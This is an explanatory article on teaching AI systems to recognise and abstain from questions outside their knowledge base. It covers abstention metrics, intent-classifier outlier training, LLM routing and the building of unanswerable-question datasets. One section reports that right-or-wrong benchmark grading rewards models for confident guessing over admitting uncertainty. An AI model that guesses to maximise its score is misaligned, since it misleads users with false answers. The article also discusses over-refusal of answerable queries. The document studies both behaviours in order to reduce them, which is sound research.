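# Training models to recognize queries outside their knowledge base

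## What does it mean for a query to fall outside a system's knowledge?

Every question-answering system works from a limited knowledge base, which may be a list of supported request types, a set of documents, a database, or the facts a language model retains from training. A query that the knowledge base does not cover is out of scope, and recognizing such queries is called out-of-scope detection. The system should decline to answer an out-of-scope query, which is called abstention, for instance by replying "I don't know" or passing the query to a person. If it answers anyway, it will often produce a hallucination, a plausible but false statement.

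Systems trained on ordinary data rarely learn to abstain, because almost every question in that data has an answer. Developers therefore add negatives, which are training examples where the correct response is to abstain, or train a separate detector to estimate whether the system should answer.

### Three knowledge bases in one bank

A bank's help assistant might have three parts. A classifier sorts incoming messages into about fifty request types, such as freezing a card or changing an address. For questions about the bank's products, a search component fetches passages from the help pages and a language model uses them to write an answer (retrieval-augmented generation). The language model answers general questions without any documents, using its parametric knowledge, which is the facts it can recall from its weights.

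A query can fall outside each part of the system in a different way. "Please change the address on my driver's license" fits none of the fifty request types, although it resembles one of them. A customer who asks whether the bank's travel insurance covers skiing is asking about a supported subject, but the help pages describe the insurance at length without mentioning winter sports, so no document contains the answer. A question about who designed the main branch goes to a language model that never memorized the architect's name.

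Some of these gaps are easier to find than others. A person can read the list of request types and, with more patience, the help pages. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so the only practical test is to ask the model questions and check its answers. The results apply only to that model, because the architect's name may be in scope for a larger model but not for a smaller one. Rare facts are the most likely to be missing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyzed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They showed that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

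A query can also be outside one knowledge base but inside another. The letters that begin a German IBAN (an international account number) don't appear on any of the bank's pages, but almost any language model can supply "DE". The bank decides whether the assistant should give that answer.

Other queries are not out of scope in this sense but still call for something other than a plain answer. Nobody can say what mortgage rates will be in ten years, and no additional help page would change that. "Why did the bank abolish savings accounts last year?" rests on a false premise if the bank did no such thing. The useful response is to correct the premise, and the help pages may contain everything needed to do so. A customer who asks how to open an account in a neighbor's name should be refused on safety grounds, even if the model could give accurate instructions. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of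 the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query itself, the model's knowledge or human values.

Datasets often mix these cases. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) sorts the requests that a document-based assistant should not simply fulfill into six categories, and only the one called "out-of-database" matches the skiing question. The others are false presuppositions, safety concerns, underspecified requests ("Is there a fee?"), nonsense, and requests for a format the system cannot produce, such as a photograph. The paper also points out that a refusal made for one reason can look like a refusal made for another. A theme park's chatbot may refuse a question about committing a financial crime only because its database has nothing on the subject, in which case the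 refusal isn't evidence of a working safety rule.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a collection of 20 datasets, excludes safety refusals and uses a different list of six categories: unknown answers, false premises, subjective questions, missing context, unclear intent, and "stale" questions about events after the model's training. The paper describes these categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Stale questions, for example, clearly involve missing parametric knowledge. Because the benchmark mixes different kinds of questions, a good average score may reveal little about how a system handles the gaps in its own knowledge base.

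### Answerability and correctness

A question is answerable from a text or database if the material contains what an answer requires, regardless of what the model does with it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise definition, in which a question has sufficient context if and only if some plausible answer to it exists given the information in the text. That answer need not be true. If a bank's page lists last year's withdrawal fee, a question about the fee is still answerable from that page, though the answer will be out of date. The answer may also require combining several facts, provided that the text states the connections between them.

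Correctness belongs to the output of a particular model. Since either property can hold without the other, there are four combinations.

| | The assistant answers correctly | The assistant answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **The help pages contain the answer** | A page gives the fee for withdrawing cash abroad with a debit card, and the assistant reports it. | The page lists debit and credit cards in adjacent rows, and the assistant reports the credit card fee. |
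| **The help pages lack the answer** | No page mentions German IBANs, but the model recalls that they begin with "DE". | No page mentions skiing, and the assistant assures the customer that the insurance covers it. |

The mixed cases, the misread fee and the remembered "DE", are common enough to matter. Joren and colleagues found that leading 2024 models answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the context was insufficient, and that models also gave wrong answers to a non-trivial share of questions when it was sufficient. A system that used a perfect detector of answerability to decide when to answer would therefore withhold many correct answers and still give many wrong ones. A bank that must be able to trace every statement to a published page would gladly give up those correct answers, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant might not.

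A model that answers answerable questions well does not necessarily recognize unanswerable ones. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) found no association, within individual models, between how well a model extracted answers from a report and whether it gave false answers to that report's unanswerable questions. However, each report had only about four answerable questions, so the measure was too noisy to rule out a modest link. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that a model's confidence in its answer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones but barely distinguishes wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones.

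How to tell an out-of-scope query from a wrong answer depends on which part of the assistant handles the query. When the assistant sorts messages by request type, it can put a message that fits a supported type under the wrong one. That is an error of correctness, because the message was in scope. When the model answers from memory, there is no source text to check, so developers usually have to infer missing knowledge from wrong answers. The label "out of scope" therefore depends on the model's own performance.

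### Why systems guess

A system trained only on answerable examples answers everything. A standard classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its fifty request types, so it assigns the driver's license request to one of them however poorly it fits. When a language model is trained on question-and-answer pairs, every question is followed by an answer, so shifting any probability toward "I don't know" makes the model's predictions of the training data worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper of the same name, describes a related limitation of pretraining, which uses examples of fluent text without labels that mark statements as true or false.

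Later stages of training could correct this, but the usual grading rewards guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under right-or-wrong grading, abstention is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. They call the proof trivial, but the result matters because this kind of grading is common. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine used it, and the other gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. A model with access to documents still has an incentive to guess when its search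 doesn't find the answer.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions, while the newer model scores −4.

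The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which exceeds zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. If the assistant has an even chance of being right about skiing, a guess is worth half a point under ordinary grading and loses a full point on average when errors cost three.

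In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on four frontier models. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This method reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded the method. With one point deducted per error, the same model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

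This evidence does not show how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from grading. The proof concerns a test-taker that maximizes its score, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations affect models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models.

### Measuring abstention

The table below shows ten queries to the bank's assistant, whose knowledge base is the help pages. The label is 1 if the pages contain the answer and 0 otherwise. A detector estimates the probability that the query is answerable, and the assistant answers when the estimate is above 0.5.

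| Query | Label | Detector's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I freeze a lost card? | 1 | 0.9 | Correct answer |
| What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad? | 1 | 0.9 | Wrong answer |
| When does the main branch open on Saturdays? | 1 | 0.8 | Correct answer |
| How long does a check take to clear? | 1 | 0.8 | Correct answer |
| Can a 16-year-old open a savings account? | 1 | 0.4 | Abstention |
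| How do I dispute a card payment? | 1 | 0.3 | Abstention |
| Does the travel insurance cover skiing? | 0 | 0.7 | Wrong answer |
| Which letters begin a German IBAN? | 0 | 0.2 | Abstention |
| Can the bank renew my driver's license? | 0 | 0.1 | Abstention |
| Who designed the main branch? | 0 | 0.1 | Abstention |

*Recall of abstention* is the share of queries calling for abstention on which the system abstained, here three of four, or 0.75. *Precision of abstention* is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, here three of five, or 0.60. The other two abstentions, on the savings account and the disputed payment, are over-refusals if the assistant would have answered those queries correctly.

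Definitions of recall vary. Kirichenko and colleagues use the one above. The formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues adds answerable questions that the system answered wrongly to the denominator, on the view that a system should abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. The misreported withdrawal fee then counts as a missed abstention, and recall falls to three of five, or 0.60. Recall under this formula therefore depends on the system's accuracy on answerable questions as well as its response to unanswerable ones.

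*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detector's success rates on the two classes. The detector classified four of the six answerable queries correctly (0.67) and three of the four unanswerable ones (0.75), for a balanced accuracy of 0.71. This measure is useful when one class is much larger than the other. One test set in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,020 answerable and 260 unanswerable questions. A detector that labeled every question answerable would reach 80 percent plain accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

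*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the detector ranks queries, independent of any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable query gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Six answerable and four unanswerable queries form 24 pairs. The detector orders all but two correctly, placing skiing above both the savings account and the disputed payment, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would eliminate the two needless abstentions and raise balanced accuracy to 0.88 without changing the AUROC. Choosing that threshold is a problem of selective prediction, which balances the share of queries answered against the risk of error.

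*Brier loss* judges the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between estimate and label, so lower is better:

Brier loss = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the estimate for query *i*, *yᵢ* its label and *n* the number of queries. The squared differences in the table add up to 1.50, for a loss of 0.15. An estimate of 0.6 for every query, which is simply the share of answerable ones, would give 0.24. If the detector halved all its estimates, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but the Brier loss would rise to 0.28.

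### Two explanations for a good score

All of these measures compare a system's behavior with labels, and a detector can match the labels for the wrong reason. Suppose the bank has collected few real questions that its help pages don't answer, so a developer creates negative examples by pairing customers' questions with help pages on unrelated subjects. A detector trained on these pairs might learn to check whether the page contains the answer, but it might equally learn to check whether the question and page share vocabulary, which predicts the label almost as well in this dataset. The two detectors could have the same AUROC on test pairs created the same way. They would differ on the skiing question, where the page is full of the word "insurance" but doesn't contain the answer.

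Existing datasets contain such cues. Wagner found that a simple classifier using only the words of each question, with no access to a language model, achieved an AUROC of 0.87 at predicting the labels in SelfAware, a widely used set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The central question about any system trained to recognize questions outside its knowledge is therefore whether its score comes from detecting missing knowledge or from recognizing how the unanswerable questions were made.

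## How is a classifier taught to reject requests that fit none of its categories?

Researchers call request types such as the bank's "intents". Until 2019, the public datasets for building request classifiers contained few if any requests outside their categories, so developers could not use them to measure how often a classifier rejected what it should. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset now known as CLINC150, which has 22,500 queries covering 150 request types in 10 domains, such as banking, travel and cooking, and another 1,200 out-of-scope queries.

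Crowd workers wrote the out-of-scope queries. They intended some of these to fit a category, but the queries fit none. They wrote others in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69 percent of the queries written to be out of scope actually were, so someone who knew all 150 categories had to check each one. The queries that passed read like ordinary requests to an assistant. For example, "Create a contact labeled mom" fits no category, although sending mom a text message is a supported request.

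### Three ways to reject a request

Larson and colleagues compared three designs. The first trains a classifier on the 150 categories alone and rejects a query when the highest probability falls below a threshold, a simple form of selective prediction. The second runs a separate binary classifier first to decide whether the query is in scope. The third adds a 151st category, "none of these", and trains it on out-of-scope examples. The table gives results for BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on these queries. BERT was the most accurate of their classifiers on in-scope requests.

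| Design | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy (%) | Out-of-scope recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None (100 queries help set the threshold) | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| Extra category | 100 | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| Extra category | 250 | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Binary classifier, most in-scope examples dropped | 250 | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| Binary classifier, Wikipedia sentences added | 250, plus 14,750 sentences | 96.0 | 40.4 |

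Rasa, a chatbot toolkit, had the best recall of any classifier, 66 percent, when trained with an extra category and 250 examples. The test was favorable because the training and test outliers came from the same collection effort and differed only in their prompts.

The proportion of out-of-scope examples mattered as well as their number. When the researchers halved the in-scope training data and kept the same 100 out-of-scope examples, recall with the extra category rose for all seven classifiers, though by less than a point for BERT. Adding Wikipedia sentences was less reliable. It helped three of the weaker classifiers, but BERT's recall was six points lower than when in-scope examples were dropped, and a small neural network's fell from 52.8 to 32.4 percent. This is probably because encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so a classifier can separate the two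 by style alone.

Better pretrained models have not solved the problem by themselves. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with an extra category and 250 out-of-scope examples. It rejected 58.1 percent of out-of-scope queries (its recall), about the same as BERT in 2019. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 73.0, which implies that about 98 percent of its rejections were correct (its precision).

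### Mixing two categories to make an outlier

Since real out-of-scope queries are expensive to collect, developers often manufacture them. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, did so without writing any text. BERT turns each training request into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that tends to be similar for requests with similar meanings. The method draws two embeddings, *h_a* and *h_b*, from different categories, picks a random number *θ* between 0 and 1, and computes

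*h* = *θ* · *h_a* + (1 − *θ*) · *h_b*.

Each mixture becomes a training example for the "none of these" category, even though it may not correspond to any actual sentence. The researchers also added open-domain outliers, sentences taken from unrelated datasets of reading-comprehension questions, business reviews and film reviews. Each training batch held roughly one part real requests, one part open-domain outliers and four parts mixtures.

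Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that the bank's classifier had three categories, with "freeze a card" at (0, 0), "change an address" at (4, 0) and "open an account" at (0, 4). Mixing the last two with *θ* = 0.75 gives

0.75 · (4, 0) + 0.25 · (0, 4) = (3, 1).

If the request to change the address on a driver's license lies near (3, 1), the classifier now has a negative example close to it. With *θ* = 0.95 the mixture is (3.8, 0.2), almost on top of "change an address", which forces the classifier to draw a tight boundary around that category. Mixtures can also do harm. If the bank had a fourth category at (2, 2), an even mixture of the same two embeddings would land on it and train the classifier to reject supported requests. When Zhan and colleagues raised the number of mixtures per batch from 400 to 5,000 on a banking dataset, accuracy dropped significantly, and they suspected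 this effect was the cause.

Mixtures can't leave the triangle formed by the three categories, because all three points have coordinates that are zero or more and add up to at most 4, and so does any weighted average of two of them. In general, mixtures stay inside the convex hull of the in-scope embeddings, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. A request for a joke might lie at (10, 10), where no choice of *θ* produces a negative. A classifier could reject everything between 0.5 and 3.5 on the line from "freeze a card" to "change an address" and label everything beyond 3.5 as an address change, including a request at 10. Training on mixtures along that line would barely penalize this classifier. Fine-tuning the encoder moves the points, but at every step the mixtures stay within the hull of the current points.

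Open-domain sentences are meant to cover the region outside the known categories. Zhan and colleagues tested what each kind of outlier contributed by hiding some of CLINC150's categories during training. The unknown requests in the test came from these hidden categories and from the dataset's 1,200 out-of-scope queries. The table shows F1 for detecting unknown requests.

| Categories known in training | Mixtures only | Open-domain only | Both |
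|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.8 | 36.9 | 92.4 |
| 50% | 85.0 | 28.8 | 90.3 |
| 75% | 80.4 | 48.3 | 86.3 |

Most of the benefit came from the mixtures, but the test favored them. When a quarter of the categories were known, nearly three-quarters of the unknown requests came from hidden categories. These belong to the same ten domains as the known categories and probably lie in the gaps between them, where mixtures also fall. The paper reports a single score for all unknown requests, so it does not show how well mixtures alone would handle more distant ones. The source of the open-domain sentences made little difference, since replacing them with banking requests or programming questions changed overall accuracy by less than a point.

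### Writing outliers as text

Other methods produce negatives that a person can read. The crudest is to delete keywords from real requests or replace them with random letters, so that "looking for a gaming laptop" might become "looking for a XYCVD QSDER". When Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) did this in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, a small classifier's average out-of-scope recall across six datasets of real customer queries rose from 0.38 to 0.49, but its recall on the queries of one gaming chatbot fell from 0.80 to 0.67. The classifier may learn to rely on the random letters, which few customers type.

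Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, trained a network to generate pseudo-queries. An autoencoder learns to compress each request into a numerical code and reconstruct the text from it. A generator then turns random noise into new codes, while a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the generator toward codes that decode into plausible requests. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the decoded text belongs to each category, and training favors generated queries for which these probabilities are evenly spread. The generated queries include "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get". The researchers then trained the request classifier to spread its probabilities evenly for such queries, so that a threshold would reject them.

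They tested the method on CLINC150 and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. For Bixby they used two sets of outliers: requests from 310 hidden request types, which resemble supported ones, and chitchat or nonsense from user logs. The table shows AUROC.

| Test outliers | Without pseudo-queries | With pseudo-queries |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 out-of-scope queries | 0.93 | 0.95 |
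| Bixby, hidden request types | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Bixby, chitchat and nonsense | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The two Bixby rows describe the same classifiers, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.99 comes entirely from the choice of test outliers. Although the researchers designed the pseudo-queries to resemble supported requests, nearly all of the gain was on chitchat. Using unlabeled user logs directly as negatives instead of the pseudo-queries reduced AUROC on the hidden request types to 0.34, worse than guessing, presumably because the logs also contained many supported requests.

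Large language models can write far more fluent negatives. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to write outliers for detectors of toxic and harmful text. These detectors don't sort requests, but they also have an extra category for outliers. For outliers close to the original subject, the prompt included in-scope examples. For distant ones, the model first wrote a few samples, which were then used as examples for generating the rest.

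The researchers also trained detectors on real outliers from the same datasets as the test, which shows how much a matching source helps. They set each detector to accept 95 percent of in-scope text and measured the share of outliers it wrongly accepted. For distant outliers, such as math problems and programming tasks, that share was close to zero whether the training outliers were real or synthetic. For outliers from one set of neighboring harm categories, it was 22 percent after training on real outliers and 56 percent after training on synthetic ones. Detectors trained on synthetic outliers also did worse in the other three comparisons on nearby subjects.

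### How the test set affects the score

A detector's F1 score depends on the share of test queries that are out of scope. Suppose a detector rejects 90 percent of out-of-scope queries and wrongly rejects 10 percent of supported ones. In a test with 750 out-of-scope queries and 250 supported ones, it makes 675 correct rejections and 25 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.93. With 250 out-of-scope queries and 750 supported ones, it makes 225 correct rejections and 75 wrong ones, and F1 falls to 0.82.

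A drop in out-of-scope F1 as the number of known categories grows doesn't necessarily mean that detection gets harder, though benchmarks are commonly read that way. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) reports that its method's out-of-scope F1 on CLINC150 fell from 95.0 with a quarter of the categories known to 87.1 with three-quarters known. The paper attributes such declines to growing overlap between known and unknown requests. But hiding fewer categories also leaves fewer unknown requests in the test, and that alone could produce a drop of this size.

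Their method doesn't train on outliers. It divides each category's embeddings into two clusters, draws a boundary around each cluster using the average distance and spread of its members, and rejects any request outside every boundary. It therefore rejects the joke at (10, 10) without a negative example nearby, although some out-of-scope samples helped set the width of the boundaries. The method was worse at sorting supported requests than DA-ADB, an earlier boundary method. With three-quarters of CLINC150's categories known, its F1 on those categories was 66.3, compared with 88.4 for DA-ADB.

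The composition of the test also affects results for DROID, a compact detector that Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) trained on both mixtures and open-domain questions. DROID combines embeddings from two frozen encoders, one for general language and one adapted to assistant requests, and trains only a small network of about 1.5 million parameters on them. It labels a query out of scope if no known category reaches a probability of 0.7. Averaged over tests with 25, 50 and 75 percent of categories known, its out-of-scope F1 was 95.9 on CLINC150, 94.1 on the banking dataset Banking77 and 93.8 on programming questions from StackOverflow. DA-ADB, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, scored 89.8, 79.3 and 85.4 on the same datasets.

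Part of DROID's lead may come from the test sets. Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to every test, including the banking one, although most of them are far from the subject of banking. When three-quarters of the banking categories are known, the added queries outnumber requests from the hidden banking categories by about three to two. DROID's lead over DA-ADB on Banking77 is also largest in that setting, at 22 points, compared with 10 points when a quarter of the categories are known. Nearly all the older methods' scores match those in Xu and colleagues' table to two decimals, and Xu and colleagues describe no such additions to their banking test. If both papers copied these scores from an earlier benchmark, DROID's scores and the older methods' scores come from different tests.

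The choice of encoder also affects performance. In an experiment on Banking77 with half the categories known, an encoder adapted to CLINC150 text gave an F1 of 92.9, while a generic version gave 78.8. The outliers added to the test set came from CLINC150 too, so the adaptation may have made them easier to recognize. However, CLINC150 contains ordinary banking requests as well, which would help with the task itself.

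DROID's experiments don't show which kind of outlier is responsible for the result, because Rashwan and colleagues never tested mixtures or open-domain questions alone. They varied the two together, from 10 of each to 1,000 of each. They say the mixtures lie outside the convex hull of the in-scope clusters, which may be true of each cluster's own hull but cannot be true of the hull of all the clusters together. They also say they set the threshold using only in-scope data, but their validation set included 221 open-domain negatives.

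### Handing doubtful requests to a language model

A large language model can classify requests from a written list of categories, without any training examples. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 150 categories of CLINC150 and the option of answering "out of scope". It rejected 85.6 percent of the out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1 percent for RoBERTa, but its accuracy on supported requests was lower, at 89.2 percent compared with 96.0. The scores imply that about one in six of the requests it rejected were supported. It was also much slower, taking a median of 981 milliseconds per request compared with RoBERTa's 2.4.

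Queries from deployed chatbots have proved harder. Arora and colleagues tested seven language models in 2024, and the best average out-of-scope recall on their six datasets was 0.64. To find out why, they wrote requests for 20 narrow categories about shopping for laptops, such as recommending one within a budget. They randomly merged up to five of these at a time into broader categories and gave each model a choice of one to five categories. Out-of-scope detection got worse as the categories became broader and as the list grew longer, and it worsened more for the language models than for a small fine-tuned classifier. Breadth had little effect on the models' accuracy on supported requests, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the problem. The experiment tested no more than five categories at once, and Haiku's later result on CLINC150 shows that good detection is possible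 with 150.

One remedy is to consider fewer categories when deciding whether to reject a query. Arora and colleagues had the model Mistral 7B pick the best match among the supported categories, with no option to reject. They then compared the model's internal representation of the query with those of training examples from that category, and rejected the query if the difference was too large. On the gaming chatbot's queries, recall on unsupported requests rose from 0.21 to 0.95, but accuracy on supported requests fell from 0.69 to 0.41.

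Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, use a large language model only for doubtful cases. A small classifier handles each request first. If the request's embedding is hard to reconstruct from the embeddings of the training data, the system sends the request to Llama 3.1 8B, along with descriptions of the classifier's three most likely categories. Llama then picks one of them or answers that the request is out of scope.

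Zaera and colleagues trained the language model to reject requests by pairing each supported request with three categories that did not fit it. Each request appears once with a category as the correct response and once with "out of scope", so the model cannot infer the label from the request's wording alone. These mismatched examples may still be too easy, because the method picks the wrong categories at random, whereas a real out-of-scope request comes with the three categories that the classifier found most similar.

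On queries from three deployed chatbots, fine-tuning raised the average F1 over all categories from 0.63 to 0.76 when the system routed requests liberally to the language model. Routing every request there did no better. Arora and colleagues' method of comparing internal representations averaged 0.75 without fine-tuning. On requests to Zaera and colleagues' own commercial system, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 0.40 to 0.70 when every request went to the language model. Precision stayed at about 0.51, so the system supported roughly half of the requests it rejected.

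Routing also limits how many out-of-scope requests the system can catch, because the small classifier has no option to reject. Depending on the uncertainty threshold, between 70 and 96 percent of the out-of-scope requests to a fitness-supplement retailer's chatbot reached the language model. The classifier assigned the rest to a supported category.

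## How are questions that the documents cannot answer made for training?

For a system that answers from documents, each training example contains a question, a passage and the correct response. Developers can turn answerable examples into unanswerable ones by changing the passage or the question.

Suppose a customer of the bank asks, "What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad with a debit card?" The search component finds this passage: "Debit cards work at cash machines worldwide. Each withdrawal abroad costs $3. The daily limit is $500, or $200 for credit cards." The answer is $3. The table lists seven ways to make a negative from this example, ordered roughly from crudest to most careful.

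| Construction | What changes | What stays fixed | What could give the label away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage | The model sees only the question | The question | Missing text, short input |
| Pair with a random passage | A page on business loans replaces the passage | The question | Few shared words |
| Remove the answer sentence | "Each withdrawal abroad costs $3" disappears | The question and the other sentences | A shorter passage, a break in its flow |
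| Substitute a passage on the same subject | A page on telling the bank about a trip replaces the passage | The question and the general subject | Somewhat fewer shared words, no price in the text |
| Swap a detail in the question | "Debit card" becomes "credit card" | The passage and the other words | Odd phrasing, a word missing from the passage |
| Have a person write a question | "What does the bank charge for exceeding the daily limit?" | The passage | Writers' habits, such as adding "never" |
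| Have one language model write a question and another verify it | "Do students pay the $3 withdrawal fee?" | The passage | The model's style, names missing from the passage |

A model that learns one of these cues has learned a shortcut, which is a surface feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not the property the label stands for. The last column lists only possible shortcuts, and experiments are needed to show which of them a trained model uses.

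### Changing the passage

Deleting the passage guarantees that the input doesn't contain the answer, but a model can fit such examples by abstaining whenever there is no passage. That rule doesn't help when a question about skiing comes with a travel insurance page that doesn't answer it.

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called CAsT-answerability that adds five randomly chosen irrelevant passages to each question. Another dataset, BoolQ-3L, pairs each question with the passage that shares the most nouns and verbs with it, which makes word overlap a weaker cue to whether the passage answers the question.

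Passage length can reveal whether a question is answerable, even when the passages are well chosen. *AGent* (2023) uses test questions from HotpotQA, which supplies both supporting paragraphs and distractors. Answerable questions come with two supporting paragraphs and unanswerable ones with two distractors, so the number of paragraphs doesn't reveal which are answerable. In *AGent*'s test sets from Natural Questions, however, answerable questions come with a short extract that contains the answer, while unanswerable ones come with an entire Wikipedia page, so length alone would nearly separate the two.

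Removing the sentence that answers a question makes the question unanswerable while keeping the document's subject and most of its vocabulary, provided that readers can't infer the answer from the remaining text. For example, if the page still said that three withdrawals abroad cost $9, a reader could work out the fee for one.

The same method works on math problems. Synthetic Unanswerable Math contains 36,480 problems, each made unanswerable in one of five ways, such as deleting a key piece of information or adding an unrealistic condition. The expected response can also contain a cue. It is a bare "I don't know", without the reasoning that normally precedes a math answer, and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) warns that training directly on such responses would teach a model to give them every time. The researchers had another model write reasoning for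 the unanswerable problems. They also used the same instructions for answerable and unanswerable problems, so that permission to abstain couldn't reveal which problems were unanswerable.

Pairing a question with a different passage on the same subject can produce a hard negative, an unanswerable example that closely resembles an answerable one, but the label is less certain. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that the new passage may still contain the answer in other words. They also note that it may contain nothing that could pass for an answer, as was true of 65 percent of the negatives in an earlier dataset they cite. A model can then abstain without understanding the question or the passage, for example when the question asks for a price and the passage contains none.

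### Changing the question

An answerable question can be made unanswerable by swapping a word or phrase in it and leaving the passage unchanged. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, used two kinds of swap. An antonym swap replaces one noun, verb or adjective with its opposite, such as changing "popular" to "unpopular" in a question about when Beyoncé started becoming popular. An entity swap replaces a name, place or date with another of the same type from the passage, which keeps the word overlap between question and passage high. When several antonym swaps were possible, the researchers kept the one whose wording the language model GPT-2 rated most probable, which avoids some odd phrasing.

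Three annotators compared these swaps with questions from two trained generators and with questions that people had written for the same 100 paragraphs.

| Source of the questions | Unanswerable (0 to 1) | Related to the passage (0 to 1) | Readable (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym and entity swaps | 0.78 | 0.97 | 2.69 |
| UNANSQ, a trained generator | 0.56 | 0.98 | 2.46 |
| CRQDA, a trained generator | 0.91 | 0.61 | 1.40 |
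| Crowd workers | 0.83 | 0.95 | 2.91 |

*Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) matched 20,240 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions and trained the UNANSQ generator on most of them. The questions in a pair differ by only 3.5 edits on average. The generator learned to make small changes, but 44 percent of its questions remained answerable. CRQDA has the most accurate labels because many of its questions are gibberish, so a model trained on them could learn to recognize broken grammar.

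Swaps fail differently, by producing questions that can still be answered from the passage. For example, one passage says that the video game *Twilight Princess* came out in North America in November 2006 and in Japan the following month. Replacing North America with Japan in a question about the launch leaves it answerable. Gautam and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of their negatives are mislabeled, and each of these teaches a model to abstain when it should answer.

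### SQuAD 2.0

The human-written questions in that comparison came from SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2018. Every question in the original SQuAD was about a Wikipedia paragraph and had an answer that a system could copy from the text. A system could therefore do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs.

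Crowd workers saw a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. The workers also saw the original answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in a similar style. They earned $10.50 an hour, with a suggested seven minutes per paragraph. The researchers discarded the questions of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer on an article, since many of these workers had misunderstood the task and quit.

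To find out what the workers had produced, the researchers read 100 of the negatives.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different entity, number or date | 21% | The passage gives a forecast from a third climate report, and the question asks about the fourth. |
| Antonym | 20% | An extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks which extinction made them decline. |
| Mutually exclusive condition | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally. |
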